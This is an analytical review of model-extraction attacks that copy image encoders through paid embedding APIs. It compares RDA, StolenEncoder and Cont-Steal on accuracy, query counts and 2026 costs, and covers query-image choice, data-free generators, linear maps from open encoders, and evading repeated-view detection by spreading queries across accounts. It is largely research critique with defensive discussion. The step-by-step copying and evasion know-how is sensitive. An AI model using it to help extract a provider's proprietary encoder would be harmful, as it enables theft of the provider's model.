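The number of training views matters about as much as the prototypes. When Wu and colleagues kept the ten-view prototypes but trained on only one view per picture per epoch, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 78.8% to 75.6%. This 3.2-point drop is larger than the 2.3-point gain from building prototypes from ten views instead of one. Training on more views takes more computing time but no extra queries.

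The ablation of the loss compares its two parts on the same ten-view prototypes. The last row repeats plain cosine regression for comparison.

| Loss | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | Traffic signs | House numbers | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive part only | 75.5% | 43.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Aligning part only | 79.7% | 43.8% | 65.6% | 56.0% | 76.7% | 72.6% |
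| Both parts | 79.4% | 44.3% | 66.8% | 62.8% | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| Cosine regression | 80.2% | 43.8% | 66.6% | 55.5% | 75.9% | 72.5% |

The contrastive part is ahead by 10 points on traffic signs, while the aligning part is ahead by more than 5 on house numbers. The full loss is mostly a compromise between them. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight of the aligning part from 0 to 10 times that of the contrastive part, accuracy rose on CIFAR10 and house numbers and fell on traffic signs. The copier can choose the weight to suit the intended task, because retraining on stored prototypes takes no queries.

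On average, however, the full loss is only 0.7 points better than cosine regression. Cosine regression on prototypes has an accuracy ratio of about 93%, higher than both Cont-Steal and RDA with one query per image. A copier could therefore get most of RDA's performance from prototypes, several training views per image and a one-line loss.

Even the 0.7-point difference may be due to chance, since Wu and colleagues report RDA's accuracy on CIFAR10 under its default settings in several places, with figures from 78.2% to 79.4%. The supplement also gives results for the contrastive part combined with only one of the two aligning terms.

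| Loss | Traffic signs | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive part only | 65.8% | 63.9% |
| With the squared-error term | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With the angle term | 55.9% | 63.0% |
| With both terms | 62.8% | 65.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the last three rows that both terms are necessary. The first row, taken from their main ablation, casts doubt on this. Adding either term alone lowers accuracy on traffic signs by almost 10 points, while adding both lowers it by only 3. In another test, they gave one term five times the weight of the other, and accuracy on traffic signs stayed above 61% whichever term was heavier. It would be strange if reducing a term to a fifth of the other's weight did little harm but removing it lowered accuracy by 6 points. Results on traffic signs may vary by several points between runs, in which case these tables can't be used to rank losses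 whose averages differ by a point or two.

The most useful missing experiment is cosine regression with one stored embedding per image as the target for five training views. If it did about as well as RDA with one query per image, neither the contrastive part nor the logarithms would explain RDA's lead over StolenEncoder.

### Work since RDA

No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to build on RDA or report better results in the same setting. Recent work on other kinds of data has used simpler losses. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (November 2025) covers encoders for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers and their citations. Its attack trains the surrogate by plain regression on the victim's embeddings instead of imitating the victim's more complex training.

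Wu and colleagues suggest reducing the number of queries by grouping similar pictures and giving each group a single prototype. All the pictures in a group would then share one target, as the views of a single picture already do, so training would lose some of the variety that made 2,500 pictures so much more useful than 500. They also leave open how to adapt RDA to larger encoders based on transformers, the architecture behind most recent large models. All the victims in their experiments were convolutional networks, including the version of CLIP they copied.

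## How many queries, which images and at what cost

The cost of a copy depends on the number of distinct images, the number of queries, the provider's fee per query, and the surrogate's training time. These quantities can move in opposite directions, yet papers often report one as if it determined the others. Liu et al. and Wu et al. both copied a public ResNet-50 that Google had trained on ImageNet with SimCLR.

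| | StolenEncoder | RDA |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images | 64,058 | 40,000 |
| Queries | 64,058 | 400,000 |
| Charge at $3.20 per 1,000 queries | $205 | $1,280 |
| Training time on one graphics card | 30.4 hours | 10.8 hours |

RDA used fewer images and about a third of the training time, but six times as many queries. The times are only roughly comparable, because the two groups used different graphics cards and RDA trained a smaller surrogate. The charges are hypothetical because both groups had downloaded the encoder and paid nothing. The rate of $3.20 is what the company Clarifai charged Liu and colleagues for its own encoder in 2022.

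### Accuracy and the number of queries

Dziedzic and colleagues measured how a surrogate's accuracy grows with the number of queries to another public ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with SimSiam. They queried it with ImageNet training images and trained the surrogate with the InfoNCE loss.

| Queries | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 88.5% |
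| 100,000 | 68.1% | 38.9% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 89.0% |
| 200,000 | 79.0% | 53.4% | 81.2% | 48.3% | 90.5% |
| 250,000 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.2% |
| Victim | 90.3% | 71.5% | 94.9% | 79.4% | 91.9% |

The number of queries a copier needs depends a lot on the downstream task. Going from 50,000 to 250,000 queries raised accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, but by less than 2 points on clothing, where the smallest budget already gave 96% of the victim's accuracy. Liu and colleagues report accuracy ratios of 98% to 108% for their copy of Google's encoder, but they tested it only on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would do on CIFAR100.

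Accuracy also grows unevenly as queries increase. On CIFAR10, the first 50,000 extra queries added 3 points, the next 100,000 added 11, and the last 50,000 added 1. On house numbers, accuracy fell by 13 points between 100,000 and 200,000 queries, while it rose on the other four tasks. Accuracy on house numbers then rose by 23 points with the next 50,000 queries.

More pictures from the same source should not make an encoder this much worse at one task, so the drop probably comes from the training run. Dziedzic and colleagues trained their ImageNet copies with learning rates of 0.1 or 1.0 and batch sizes of 256 or 512, and these settings may differ between rows. If they kept the number of epochs fixed, the runs with more pictures also had more weight updates. The 15-point rise on CIFAR10 between the smallest and largest budgets is big enough to take seriously, but the shape of the curve between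 them is not reliable.

A budget of 250,000 queries is about a fifth of the number of images in the ImageNet training set. Dziedzic and colleagues describe it as a fifth of the queries used to train the victim, which is incorrect because training passes over each image many times. A copier with 250,000 ImageNet images could also train an encoder on them without querying the victim. In the small-scale test by Liu and colleagues, such local pretraining came within 8 points of StolenEncoder. The ImageNet comparison has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 80.0% came from the victim.

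Copies of smaller victims stop improving much earlier. Dziedzic and colleagues also copied their CIFAR10 encoder using only pictures of house numbers. The table's middle three columns show the CIFAR10 accuracy of copies trained with three different losses, and the last shows the InfoNCE copy's accuracy on house numbers.

| Queries | Squared error | SoftNN | InfoNCE | InfoNCE, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
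| 500 | 36.1% | 39.3% | 35.7% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 72.7% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 60.4% | 59.3% | 73.1% |
| 20,000 | 58.1% | 67.2% | 69.3% | 72.8% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 67.1% |
| Victim | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 65.1% |

Squared error was 5 points ahead of InfoNCE with 1,000 and 5,000 queries, level with it at 10,000, and 11 points behind at 20,000. It gained little after the first 10,000 queries, while the two contrastive losses kept improving until about 20,000 or 30,000.

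Accuracy in the last column rises well above the victim's 65.1% and then falls most of the way back. Perhaps more queries make the surrogate behave more like the victim, including its weakness with digits. The pattern does not hold with squared error, where accuracy on house numbers stayed between 56% and 60% from 1,000 queries onwards.

Liu and colleagues state their budgets as a percentage of the victim's training data. At 3%, which is between 1,500 and 3,150 images for their three small victims, StolenEncoder's accuracy on traffic signs was already close to the victim's. The same percentage does not apply to larger encoders. Liu and colleagues copied CLIP with 113,000 images, less than 0.03% of its training data, whereas 3% would have been 12 million.

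### Which images to send

Liu and colleagues found that the source of the query pictures made little difference, and not only for their CIFAR10 victim. For a victim trained on photographs of food, the traffic-sign classifier built on the surrogate was 78.2% accurate with query pictures from the victim's training set, 78.0% with new pictures from the same collection and 78.1% with ImageNet pictures. For the STL10 victim, accuracy was 0.8 points higher with ImageNet pictures than with new STL10 pictures.

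Sha and colleagues found much larger differences. Their copies of a BYOL encoder trained on CIFAR10 agreed with it on more than 80% of test images when the queries were CIFAR10 or STL10 pictures, but on only about 65% when they were house numbers or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The house-number and clothing sets each have more training pictures than CIFAR10, so a shortage of pictures does not explain the gap.

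The two findings are compatible, because Liu and colleagues never used a narrow collection of images to copy an encoder trained on a broad one. ImageNet, STL10 and CIFAR10 all contain photographs of many kinds of animals and objects. Liu and colleagues' food encoder was trained on a narrow collection, but the copier used varied pictures from ImageNet. Sha and colleagues also found only a small loss for STL10 when the copier switched to a different but varied source.

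Wu and colleagues varied the source of the pictures while keeping the number at 2,500. The victim was again a CIFAR10 encoder, and they used RDA with its usual ten views per picture.

| Source of the queries | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 81.3% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Traffic signs | 68.5% | 54.8% | 73.7% |
| House numbers | 63.6% | 42.0% | 68.8% |

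On traffic sign classification, querying with pictures of traffic signs did 8 points worse than querying with Tiny ImageNet. Pictures of house numbers were the worst queries for every task, including classifying house numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the diversity of Tiny ImageNet draws out a broader range of the victim's responses. A surrogate trained on 2,500 traffic signs learns little about how the victim responds to anything else.

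Poorly chosen query images can lower a surrogate's accuracy more than a small query budget does. Using InfoNCE, the surrogate of Dziedzic and colleagues reached 75.5% on CIFAR10 with 9,000 CIFAR10 images, but only 71.8% with 50,000 images of house numbers. The CIFAR10 images had an advantage because they came from the test set on which the researchers measured accuracy. But the surrogate trained on house numbers was also worse on STL10, where neither source had that advantage, reaching 57.6% compared with 64.6%.

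With 50,000 queries to the ImageNet victim, ImageNet training pictures gave better InfoNCE copies than CIFAR10 pictures on all five tasks, by 3.4 points on CIFAR10 itself and by 10.6 on house numbers. The victim had been trained on those ImageNet pictures, but they had no consistent advantage over ImageNet test pictures. Copies made with the training pictures scored higher on CIFAR10 (65.2% against 64.0%) and lower on house numbers (62.1% against 63.7%).

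One result doesn't fit the variety explanation. When Sha and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder, pictures of house numbers gave 89.3% agreement on CIFAR10, almost the same as STL10's 90.5%, while pictures of clothing gave only 59.8%. House numbers are a narrow subject, but the photographs are in colour and have varied backgrounds. The clothing pictures are greyscale with plain backgrounds, so a surrogate trained on them gets no examples of how the victim responds to colour. It is unclear why house numbers worked so much better on CLIP than on the BYOL encoder.

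### Queries from a generator

A copier without suitable pictures can train a second network, a generator, to make them. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to encoders in *Data-Free Encoder Stealing Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. Their method, DaES, sends synthetic pictures to the victim and trains the surrogate to reduce the distance between the two encoders' embeddings.

*MAZE* (2020), which describes an earlier attack on classifiers, explains why training a generator is difficult. The attack trains its generator to produce inputs on which the victim and surrogate disagree, because training on those improves the surrogate most. Improving the generator by gradient descent requires knowing how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. The copier can calculate the surrogate's contribution to that change but not the victim's, because the service does not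 return gradients.

The copier can estimate the gradient by changing the picture and sending it again. Let x be a generated picture made up of D numbers, ℓ(x) the disagreement on it, u a random direction of length 1, and ε a small step. One standard estimate of the gradient is

g ≈ D · [ℓ(x + εu) − ℓ(x)]/ε · u

Averaging over m random directions makes the gradient estimate more accurate and takes m + 1 queries per picture. Estimation gets harder as the number of values to adjust grows. A generator has millions of weights, but a picture of CIFAR10's size has only 3,072 numbers, so MAZE estimates the gradient for the picture and then calculates the effect on the weights locally.

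A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a gradient estimated from ten random directions has an average cosine similarity of only about 0.06 to the true gradient. Training therefore has to rely on errors cancelling out over many pictures. With ten directions per picture, a single update of the generator on a batch of 128 pictures takes 1,408 queries (11 per picture), and a thousand updates take 1.4 million. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR10 picture, which makes the estimates noisier still. Attacks of this kind on classifiers have produced little but noise when limited to a few thousand queries.

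Zhang and colleagues report that DaES improves on the accuracy of earlier methods by up to 6.20% across their encoders and datasets, so the typical gain is smaller. They justify the method by arguing that a dataset resembling the victim's training data is expensive and hard to get. The results with ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet weaken this argument for encoders of everyday photographs, because freely available pictures from a different source worked about as well as the victim's own. A generator makes more sense for a specialised victim, such as an encoder of medical scans, if no varied public collection covers its subject.

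Generated pictures may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Some defences analyse the distribution of a customer's queries, and Dziedzic and colleagues note that these defences fail against attacks that use only natural pictures.

### The Clarifai bill

Most of the query costs in this literature are simulated. Wu and colleagues avoided commercial services because of the legal risk. Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai $16, at $3.20 per thousand images, to run 5,000 STL10 images through its General Embedding encoder. Training the surrogate then took about six minutes. They also notified Clarifai that its encoder could be copied.

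They compare this with the $931.60 they paid to use Clarifai's embeddings directly for four tasks. That sum is correct to within a cent, since the digits, clothing, house-number and traffic-sign datasets contain 291,128 training and test images, and embedding each one once at Clarifai's price costs $931.61. Classifiers built on the surrogate were slightly less accurate on three of the four tasks, with the largest loss on traffic signs (58.2% versus 61.0%), and slightly more accurate on house numbers.

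Copying saves money here because the four collections are large. It takes a fixed 5,000 queries, while direct use takes one query per picture. A shop that needs to embed only 5,000 pictures would pay $16 either way, and direct use would give it the original encoder's embeddings rather than a copy's. Copying is cheaper above that number, and the saving grows with every new picture the shop classifies, not counting the cost of running the surrogate.

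### Cont-Steal's cost estimate

Sha and colleagues also estimate that a Cont-Steal copy costs $12, but this appears to leave out the repeated queries. About $2 of it pays for 37 to 44 minutes on a rented A100 graphics card at $2.934 an hour. The rest buys 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand, a price they took from Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition.

Those queries would cover only 100 pictures over 100 epochs, and the reported training time of 37 minutes is too long for such a small set. In Wu and colleagues' timing tests, Cont-Steal processed 250,000 views in about four minutes, or roughly 1,000 per second. At that speed, 100 epochs on 100 pictures would take about ten seconds. The two groups' computers may differ in speed, but not by a factor of more than 200.

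The $10 more likely covers 10,000 pictures queried once each. If so, a run of 100 epochs takes a million queries, which cost $1,000 at the stated price, about 17 times the $58.68 it costs to train the SimCLR encoder from scratch. At that price, Cont-Steal would be cheaper than training from scratch only if the copier used at most 568 pictures. The $12 estimate would be about right for a method that stores and reuses the embeddings, such as StolenEncoder.

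### Prices in 2026

Queries have become much cheaper. Future AGI, which routes requests to other firms' models, listed *Amazon Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings v1.0* at $0.00006 per image as of 12 May 2026. If this third-party figure is right, a thousand queries cost six cents, about a fiftieth of what Clarifai charged in 2022.

The table applies three prices to the methods Wu and colleagues compared on the same 2,500 images. The last column converts the methods' training times into costs at the hourly rate Sha and colleagues used.

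| Method | Queries | At $3.20 per 1,000 | At $1 per 1,000 | At $0.06 per 1,000 | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | $8.00 | $2.50 | $0.15 | $0.27 |
| RDA, ten views | 25,000 | $80.00 | $25.00 | $1.50 | $0.52 |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | $800.00 | $250.00 | $15.00 | $0.20 |

Choosing StolenEncoder over Cont-Steal saves $792 at Clarifai's price but less than $15 at the 2026 price. At the 2026 price, StolenEncoder's queries cost less than its computing, and testing can cost more than either. Wu and colleagues tested the surrogate after every epoch to choose the best version, which took another 13 minutes, or about 64 cents, for each method.

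Lower prices also change the other comparisons. Embedding all 291,128 pictures from the four tasks of Liu and colleagues would now cost $17.47, and 5,000 queries to make a copy would cost 30 cents. The copy is still far cheaper in relative terms, but it would save a customer only about $17. A million queries for Cont-Steal would cost $60, about as much as training the small SimCLR encoder from scratch.

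These prices cover the queries, whether or not they produce a good copy. The victims in the table are small encoders trained on CIFAR10, and a commercial encoder from 2026 may take far more queries to copy well. At this rate, though, ten million queries would cost only $600. A copier with that much to spend has little financial reason to reuse pictures. For the $15 that Cont-Steal spends on 100 views each of 2,500 pictures, the copier could query 250,000 different pictures once each, as Dziedzic and colleagues did with their ImageNet victim.

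### Repeated views as a warning sign

A service that rejects repeated views needs a threshold for how similar two embeddings must be to count as a match, and Wu and colleagues point out that this threshold is hard to choose. For example, Dziedzic and colleagues tested a detector that missed 9% of the repeated pictures and wrongly flagged 31% of the unrelated ones when the threshold was loose. With a strict threshold, it missed 34% and wrongly flagged 7%.

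At these rates, a single pair of queries gives only weak evidence, but RDA sends ten views of each picture, which make 45 pairs. If the strict threshold's error rates apply to each pair, the service can expect about 30 matches among the ten views, compared with 3 among ten unrelated pictures. It could ignore isolated matches and act only on clusters, which would greatly reduce false alarms. Cont-Steal's hundred views of each picture make 4,950 pairs.

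Such a rule would still flag some honest customers, since a shop may upload several photographs of the same shoe, and consecutive frames of a video are often nearly identical. An attacker could also break up the clusters by spreading the views over several accounts. But to send only one view of each picture from each account, RDA would need ten accounts and Cont-Steal a hundred. To detect this, the service would have to compare embeddings across customers.

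StolenEncoder and the version of RDA with one query per picture do not create this pattern. At 2026 prices, avoiding detection is a stronger reason to send each picture only once than saving money.

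## Starting the surrogate from an open pretrained encoder

The number of queries needed to copy an encoder also depends on the surrogate's starting weights. In StolenEncoder, Liu and colleagues start the surrogate from random weights, so it has to learn everything, from edges and textures to the difference between a cat and a dog, from the copier's pictures and the victim's replies. A copier can instead start from an open encoder, meaning one with public weights, such as DINOv2 or OpenAI's original CLIP. These encoders already respond to most of these features.

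The copier can fine-tune all the open encoder's weights to reproduce the victim's embeddings. The losses in the earlier sections work unchanged, with an added layer if the two encoders return embeddings of different lengths. The copier can use less compute by freezing the open encoder and training only a small map from its embeddings to the victim's. The surrogate is then the open encoder followed by the map. The open encoder processes each picture only once, and fitting a linear map to the stored pairs of embeddings takes seconds.

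Fine-tuning can change which features of a picture the network responds to, but it adjusts millions of weights and may damage useful features if the pictures are few or all alike. A frozen encoder keeps its features but cannot gain new ones. If it gives two pictures the same embedding, any map applied to that embedding will give both pictures the same output, however many queries the copier sends.

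### Fitting a linear map

Suppose the open encoder returns 768 numbers for each picture and the victim returns 512. A linear map from the open encoder's embedding to the victim's is a matrix W with 512 rows and 768 columns, or 393,216 weights. If the victim's embedding is exactly W times the open encoder's embedding for every picture, each reply provides 512 equations, one for each number in it. Querying 768 pictures therefore provides 393,216 equations, as many as there are weights.

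To solve them, the copier puts the 768 open embeddings side by side as the columns of a square matrix P, and the victim's embeddings of the same pictures as the columns of a matrix R. Then

R = WP, so W = RP⁻¹

The inverse exists if the open embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For example, with two numbers per embedding, the victim might return (3, 4) for a picture with open embedding (1, 0), and (1, 2) for one with open embedding (0, 1). For any picture with open embedding (2, 1), the victim must then return 2 × (3, 4) + (1, 2) = (7, 10). If the relation also includes a constant offset, one more picture is enough to find it.

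No two real encoders are related exactly linearly, so 768 queries are a bad choice. With that many, the map reproduces every stored reply perfectly, including the part that no linear map can explain, and can be wildly wrong on new pictures. With more pictures than unknowns, least squares averages out much of this error. In the textbook case, where the embeddings follow a normal distribution and the deviations from linearity behave like independent noise, the expected squared error on new pictures is (N − 1)/(N − 769) times that of the best possible linear map, where N is the number of queries. This factor is about 2 with 1,536 queries and 1.11 with 7,680 queries, which would cost 46 cents at six cents per thousand. Penalizing large weights gives usable maps from fewer queries.

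More queries cannot reduce the error of the best linear map, so how good a copy this method can produce depends on how close to linear the relation is.

### How nearly linear the relation is

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, where they compared separately trained encoders of images and captions. They paired OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, and with two related models, SigLIP and FLAVA. They restricted the map between two models' embeddings to an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the embeddings but cannot stretch them. To fit it, they subtracted each model's average embedding, multiplied the two sets of embeddings together to get a cross-correlation matrix, and took its singular value decomposition. This splits the matrix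 into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and dropping the stretch leaves the best orthogonal map.

On photographs of pets, the map raised the cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same picture from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The embeddings are then close but far from identical, since unit vectors with those similarities are still 0.45 to 0.63 apart.

Part of the similarity may come from the averages. After rotating an embedding, Gupta and colleagues add back the target model's average, and embeddings of pet photographs are probably similar to one another. If pairs of them had an average cosine similarity of 0.5, a map that returned the average embedding for every picture would score about 0.71. Leaving out the averages hardly changed how often a mapped embedding's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class, which is better evidence for the rotation.

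Fitting the map also took few pictures. For CLIP and FLAVA, classification accuracy with mapped embeddings levelled off once the fit included 10 to 15 of the 37 breeds, or 800 to 1,200 pictures at about 80 per breed. A map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, a collection of varied objects, although the researchers recomputed both models' averages on the new pictures, which would take a copier some extra queries.

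The near-rotation has a theoretical explanation. The ideal contrastive model scores an image and a caption by the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If two training sets are filtered from the same data, and the filters act on images and captions independently, this score is the same for both models up to a constant. Gupta and colleagues prove that if two models give the same image–caption similarities on enough independent examples, a linear map relates their image embeddings. Because both models scale their embeddings to length 1, this map cannot stretch them, provided the images are varied enough. Real models only approximate the ideal score, and the argument does not cover victims trained without captions, such as SimCLR or MAE encoders.

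In the same experiments, an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network both gave higher similarity between image embeddings than the orthogonal map did, but they worked poorly on text embeddings. The orthogonal map, though fitted only on images, also aligned the two models' text encoders. A copier who wants to use the surrogate with a CLIP victim's text encoder therefore has a reason to prefer the orthogonal map.

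*DuoJEPA* (2026) also finds that a rotation captures most of the linear relation between two self-supervised embedding spaces. For radiographs and their written reports, a scaled rotation found the right partner in 77% to 80% of cases, compared with 75% to 78% for an unrestricted linear map. For satellite images, the scaled rotation reached 83% to 84% and the unrestricted map 83% to 86%. These are specialised encoders, and finding the right partner is a looser test than reproducing its embedding.

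The relation may be less simple when the encoders were trained differently. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) relies on linear maps from arbitrary vision models to CLIP. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), however, describes the spaces of DINOv2 and CLIP as sometimes very different and hard to align directly without losing compatibility with CLIP's text embeddings. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) mapped DINOv2's embeddings of everyday objects to CLIP's, and the worst matches included banners, pennants, scoreboards and jerseys, which often carry writing. CLIP learned from captions and probably represents writing in more detail than DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

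A copier can get an early indication of whether a rotation will work by comparing the open encoder's dot products between pairs of pictures with the target's. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two encoders give nearly the same dot products, some orthogonal map brings their embeddings close together, and it bounds the remaining distance. 500 queries give 124,750 pairs to compare. Poor agreement would rule out a good rotation, but not a linear map that also stretches the space.

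### Why an open start should save queries

The argument for starting from an open encoder assumes that this encoder already captures most of the distinctions the victim makes. This is most plausible if the victim is a fine-tuned version of an open encoder. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on language models had this advantage, since victim and copy started from the same public encoder. For unrelated encoders, the results on CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA support the assumption for broad categories such as pet breeds, but the banners and scoreboards suggest that it can fail for particular kinds of picture.

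The argument also depends on a copier being able to learn the remaining differences from few queries. About a thousand pictures were enough to match classes across CLIP and FLAVA. Matching individual embeddings closely may take a more flexible map or fine-tuning, and there is no comparable figure for how many pictures either would need. The pictures also have to be varied, as they do for any copy.

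Fine-tuning also requires that training on the victim's embeddings preserve the open encoder's useful features. A common precaution is to train the added layer alone first, then all the weights at a low learning rate. Otherwise, the untrained layer's large early errors can disrupt the encoder's features.

The last assumption is that a randomly initialised surrogate needs many extra queries to learn features the open encoder already has. This is doubtful for small victims. StolenEncoder nearly matched its CIFAR10 victim on traffic signs with 1,500 queries, and local pretraining reached much of the same performance with none, so starting from an open encoder could not save many queries in that case. It could help more with large victims, such as the ImageNet encoder that Dziedzic and colleagues could not match on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100 even with 250,000 queries.

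No published experiment on image encoders appears to test the conclusion directly. Such a test would copy the same victim twice at each of several query budgets, using the same architecture, pictures and queries but starting once from an open encoder's weights and once from random weights.

For text, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) reconstructed documents from their embeddings in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*. They froze an open encoder and trained a small adapter on 8,000 leaked pairs of documents and embeddings. The attack's success varied by less than two points across open encoders. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) started from the public language model BERT, added a learned linear layer, and closely matched the search quality of embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300.

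### Copying classifiers with pretrained surrogates

The closest evidence for images comes from copying classifiers. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) used 5,000 ImageNet pictures as queries to copy classifiers that return only a label. One victim, a ResNet-18 with public ImageNet weights and a new last layer trained on CIFAR10, classified 80.74% of the test images correctly. The table shows how often each of four surrogates gave the same answer as this victim. A ViT (vision transformer) processes an image as a sequence of patches.

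| Surrogate | Source of its starting weights | Layers trained | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet, 1.2 million images | all | 64.53% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 1.2 million images | last only | 69.42% |
| ViT-L/16 | larger ImageNet, 14 million images | last only | 73.20% |
| ViT-B/16 from CLIP | images with captions | last only | 77.12% |

The CLIP surrogate agreed with the victim 12.6 points more often than the ResNet-34 did. Both started from pretrained weights, so the gap does not measure the benefit of pretraining. The two surrogates differ in architecture, in pretraining data and in how much of the network the researchers trained. They trained about 21 million weights in the ResNet-34 on 4,500 labels (they used the other 500 to choose settings), but only the last layer of the CLIP surrogate. Training fewer weights may explain much of the gap.

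The ResNet-18 surrogate shows how much the labels limit the copy. It has the same frozen weights as the victim, so the copier only has to recover the victim's last layer, which has 5,130 parameters. Yet it agreed with the victim on 69.42% of the test images. If the service had returned embeddings from the layer before the last, they would have exactly matched those from the copier's own public network, and the copier would have needed no training. We can therefore infer little from these results about how many queries a copier needs when the victim returns embeddings.

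A stronger open encoder did not always help. Raj and Varma found that on two other datasets, one of indoor scenes and one with 256 object categories, the ResNet-34 copied small victims about as well as the transformers, or better. It fell behind on larger victims. With a ViT-B/16 victim trained on indoor scenes, the ResNet-34 reached 25.44% agreement and the ViT-L/16 reached 46.79%.

### What the copy owes to the open encoder

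The main objection to starting from an open encoder is that a good surrogate may get most of its quality from that encoder and little from the victim. Some of the surrogates that Raj and Varma trained were more accurate than the classifiers they copied. The ViT-L/16 trained on labels from the ResNet-18 classified 82.97% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 80.74% for the ResNet-18 itself. With a ResNet-34 as the victim, the surrogate reached 88.92% and the victim 81.96%. The extra accuracy probably came from the features the transformer already had.

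Agreement with the victim can also overstate how much a surrogate has copied, because two accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the ViT-L/16 and the ResNet-18 victim would agree on 67.4% of the images. They agreed on 73.2%, which is 5.8 points more. The ResNet-18 surrogate was only 67.02% accurate, so its expected agreement was 54.8%, and its actual agreement was 14.6 points higher. It was a much worse classifier than the ViT-L/16 but shared more of the victim's particular behaviour. Not all of the excess agreement is evidence of copying, because unrelated classifiers also tend to fail on the same difficult images.

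Experiments that start from an open encoder should include that encoder, before any queries, as a control. The same downstream classifiers should be trained on it, and their accuracy and agreement with the victim's classifiers measured. Suppose the victim scores 80%, the surrogate 78% and the original open encoder 77%. The surrogate reaches 97.5% of the victim's accuracy, but it scores only one point higher than the open encoder. If the open encoder had scored 60%, the gain would have been 18 points. If the copier fine-tunes the encoder, a second control should train the open encoder further on the same pictures without the victim, because some of the gain could come from the pictures.

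For a frozen encoder with a linear map, algebra answers much of the question in advance. A linear probe on the surrogate computes a weighted sum of the mapped embedding's entries for each category. If u holds these weights and O(x) is the open embedding of picture x, then

u · (W O(x)) = (Wᵀu) · O(x)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The right side is a linear probe on the open encoder itself. Every linear classifier that someone can build on the surrogate is therefore also available on the open encoder without querying the victim. The same holds for classifiers with hidden layers, since their first step is also a weighted sum. The map can still help when labels are scarce, because it emphasises the directions that vary most in the victim's embeddings and reduces 768 inputs to 512. With plenty of labels, this advantage should disappear.

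Such a copier has taken the victim's coordinate system but little of its ability to recognise things. The coordinate system can still be valuable, because the mapped embeddings can search an index built with the victim's embeddings. Gupta and colleagues propose the same technique for a legitimate purpose, switching to a new model without recomputing billions of stored embeddings. Customers with large indexes could therefore move more easily from the victim's owner to a rival. An experiment on this kind of copying needs a different control, because an open encoder would not be expected to share the victim's coordinates before the first query. As a control, *DuoJEPA* fits the map to randomly mismatched pairs, which left retrieval at chance.

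Fine-tuning can transfer recognition ability as well as coordinates, but only where the victim has abilities the surrogate lacks. How much of a surrogate's ability came from the victim is also uncertain, to a lesser degree, when the surrogate starts from random weights. A StolenEncoder copy of the CIFAR10 encoder classified 77.04% of house numbers correctly, compared with the victim's 59.63%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the copier's ImageNet pictures resemble house numbers more than the victim's training pictures do. When they copied a much weaker victim, a VGG19 network that supported only 26.88% accuracy on traffic signs, the ResNet-34 surrogate reached 41.69%. The copier's architecture and pictures evidently contributed some of that accuracy.

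The choice of downstream tasks also matters. In Raj and Varma's experiments, a linear layer on the public ViT-L/16 classified 97.61% of CIFAR10 images correctly. A surrogate that started from those weights would score about as high before its first query, so its CIFAR10 accuracy could show almost nothing about what it had learned from a victim.

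## CLIP, masked-image and recent large encoders as victims

A copy of CLIP has more to reproduce than a copy of most other encoders, because CLIP can also classify images by comparing their embeddings with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes this method, called zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples. A full copy of CLIP's image encoder should also work this way when paired with the original text encoder.

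### Zero-shot use of a copied encoder

Text embeddings are easy to get. OpenAI published CLIP's text encoder along with its image encoder. If a provider keeps its text encoder private but sells text embeddings, the copier can buy the embeddings of the category names. A thousand categories take a thousand queries, and the copier can reuse the embeddings for any number of pictures.

The harder question is how close the surrogate's image embeddings have to be to the victim's. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* gives a lemma on this. Write V(x) and S(x) for the victim's and surrogate's embeddings of an input x, and T_k for the text embedding of label k, all scaled to length 1. The lemma assumes that, for some small distance ε,

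- the two encoders' embeddings of every queried input are less than ε apart, and
- every new input has a queried input less than ε away from it, in the victim's space and in the surrogate's.

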